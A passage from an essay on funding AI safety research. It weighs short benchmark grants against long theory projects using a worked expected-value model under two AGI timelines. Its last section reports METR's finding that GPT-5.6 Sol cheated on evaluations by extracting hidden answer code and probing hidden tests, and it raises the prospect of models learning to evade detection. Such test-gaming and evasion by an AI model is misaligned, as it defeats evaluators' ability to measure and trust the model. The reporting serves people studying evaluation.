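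Independent donors may also depend on the AI companies more than the objection assumes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. Donors who sell their shares no longer depend on the companies, but those who keep them will have less to give if the companies lose value, which is also when the companies might cut their own grants.

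Concentrating on tests is a sensible default for a fund this small. The companies behind it could support other research by giving separately to a programme that other people control, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project.

### If advanced AI arrives soon

There is another objection to long projects, which applies to every funder. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, research that takes longer may come too late to help. A simple formula makes the objection easier to examine:

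value = chance of success × chance that results arrive in time × benefit

The hypothetical benchmark described earlier has an 80% chance of success and a benefit of 1 unit, while the hypothetical theory has a 2% chance and a benefit of 100 units. In this example, both cost the same, the benchmark takes one year and the theory five, and each produces usable results on its last day. "In time" means before advanced AI arrives.

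Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", according to Singh. His remark isn't a formal forecast, but it can stand in for an early one, with an even chance that advanced AI arrives within two years.

The late forecast is invented and gives an even chance by 2041. In February 2026, OpenAI gave some reason to take a slower timeline seriously when it said that progress towards artificial general intelligence might depend on fundamental breakthroughs.

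Suppose the chance that advanced AI has not yet arrived halves every two years on the early forecast and every 15 years on the late one. After *t* years, that chance is 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the halving time in years.

| | One-year benchmark | Five-year theory project |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 0.8 × 0.707 × 1 = 0.57 | 0.02 × 0.177 × 100 = 0.35 |
| Late forecast | 0.8 × 0.955 × 1 = 0.76 | 0.02 × 0.794 × 100 = 1.59 |

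The benchmark is the better choice under the early forecast, but the theory project is worth about twice as much as the benchmark under the late one. The two are worth the same if advanced AI has an even chance of arriving within about three years.

A funder who can't decide between the forecasts should not act as if the early one were true. If both are equally likely, the theory project's average value is 0.97 and the benchmark's is 0.66, because the theory project's advantage if there is time to use it is larger than its disadvantage if there isn't.

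These results depend heavily on the invented inputs. The theory project would win even on the early forecast if its chance of success were above 3.2%, and it would lose even on the late forecast if that chance were below about 1%. Nobody reading a proposal can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 4% chance.

The theory may also need further work before anyone can use it. If that takes another five years, the project's value falls to 0.06 on the early forecast and 1.26 on the late one. But the late forecast also overstates the benchmark's value, because a test written for today's models may be of little use in 2041.

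The early forecast also complicates the best reply to the sceptic. If companies expect much stronger systems soon, they have a reason to pay for research on controlling them, but they also expect to have less time for it. They should therefore prefer work that could be ready within two or three years, such as scalable oversight, to a theory that might take ten. Theorists can try to work faster, and Resolution is looking for ones who agree on the need to "move quickly on alignment".

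### When a test can't measure the model

The benchmark's 80% chance of success may be too high. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR's usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

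The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports three estimates for GPT-5.6. The lowest is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR didn't consider any of them robust, but it still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

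If problems like this cut the benchmark's chance of success from 80% to 50% (also an invented number), its value on the early forecast would fall to 0.35, the same as the theory project's. But we can't tell from one case how often tests will fail this way. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can influence how much a model cheats, so better test design might solve part of the problem, and a one-year grant could pay for that.

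METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. If later models misbehave much less, the results will be harder to interpret, because the models may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that traditional testing before release can't determine which, because that would require deep access to a company's internal systems. Outside researchers testing a released model have even less information.
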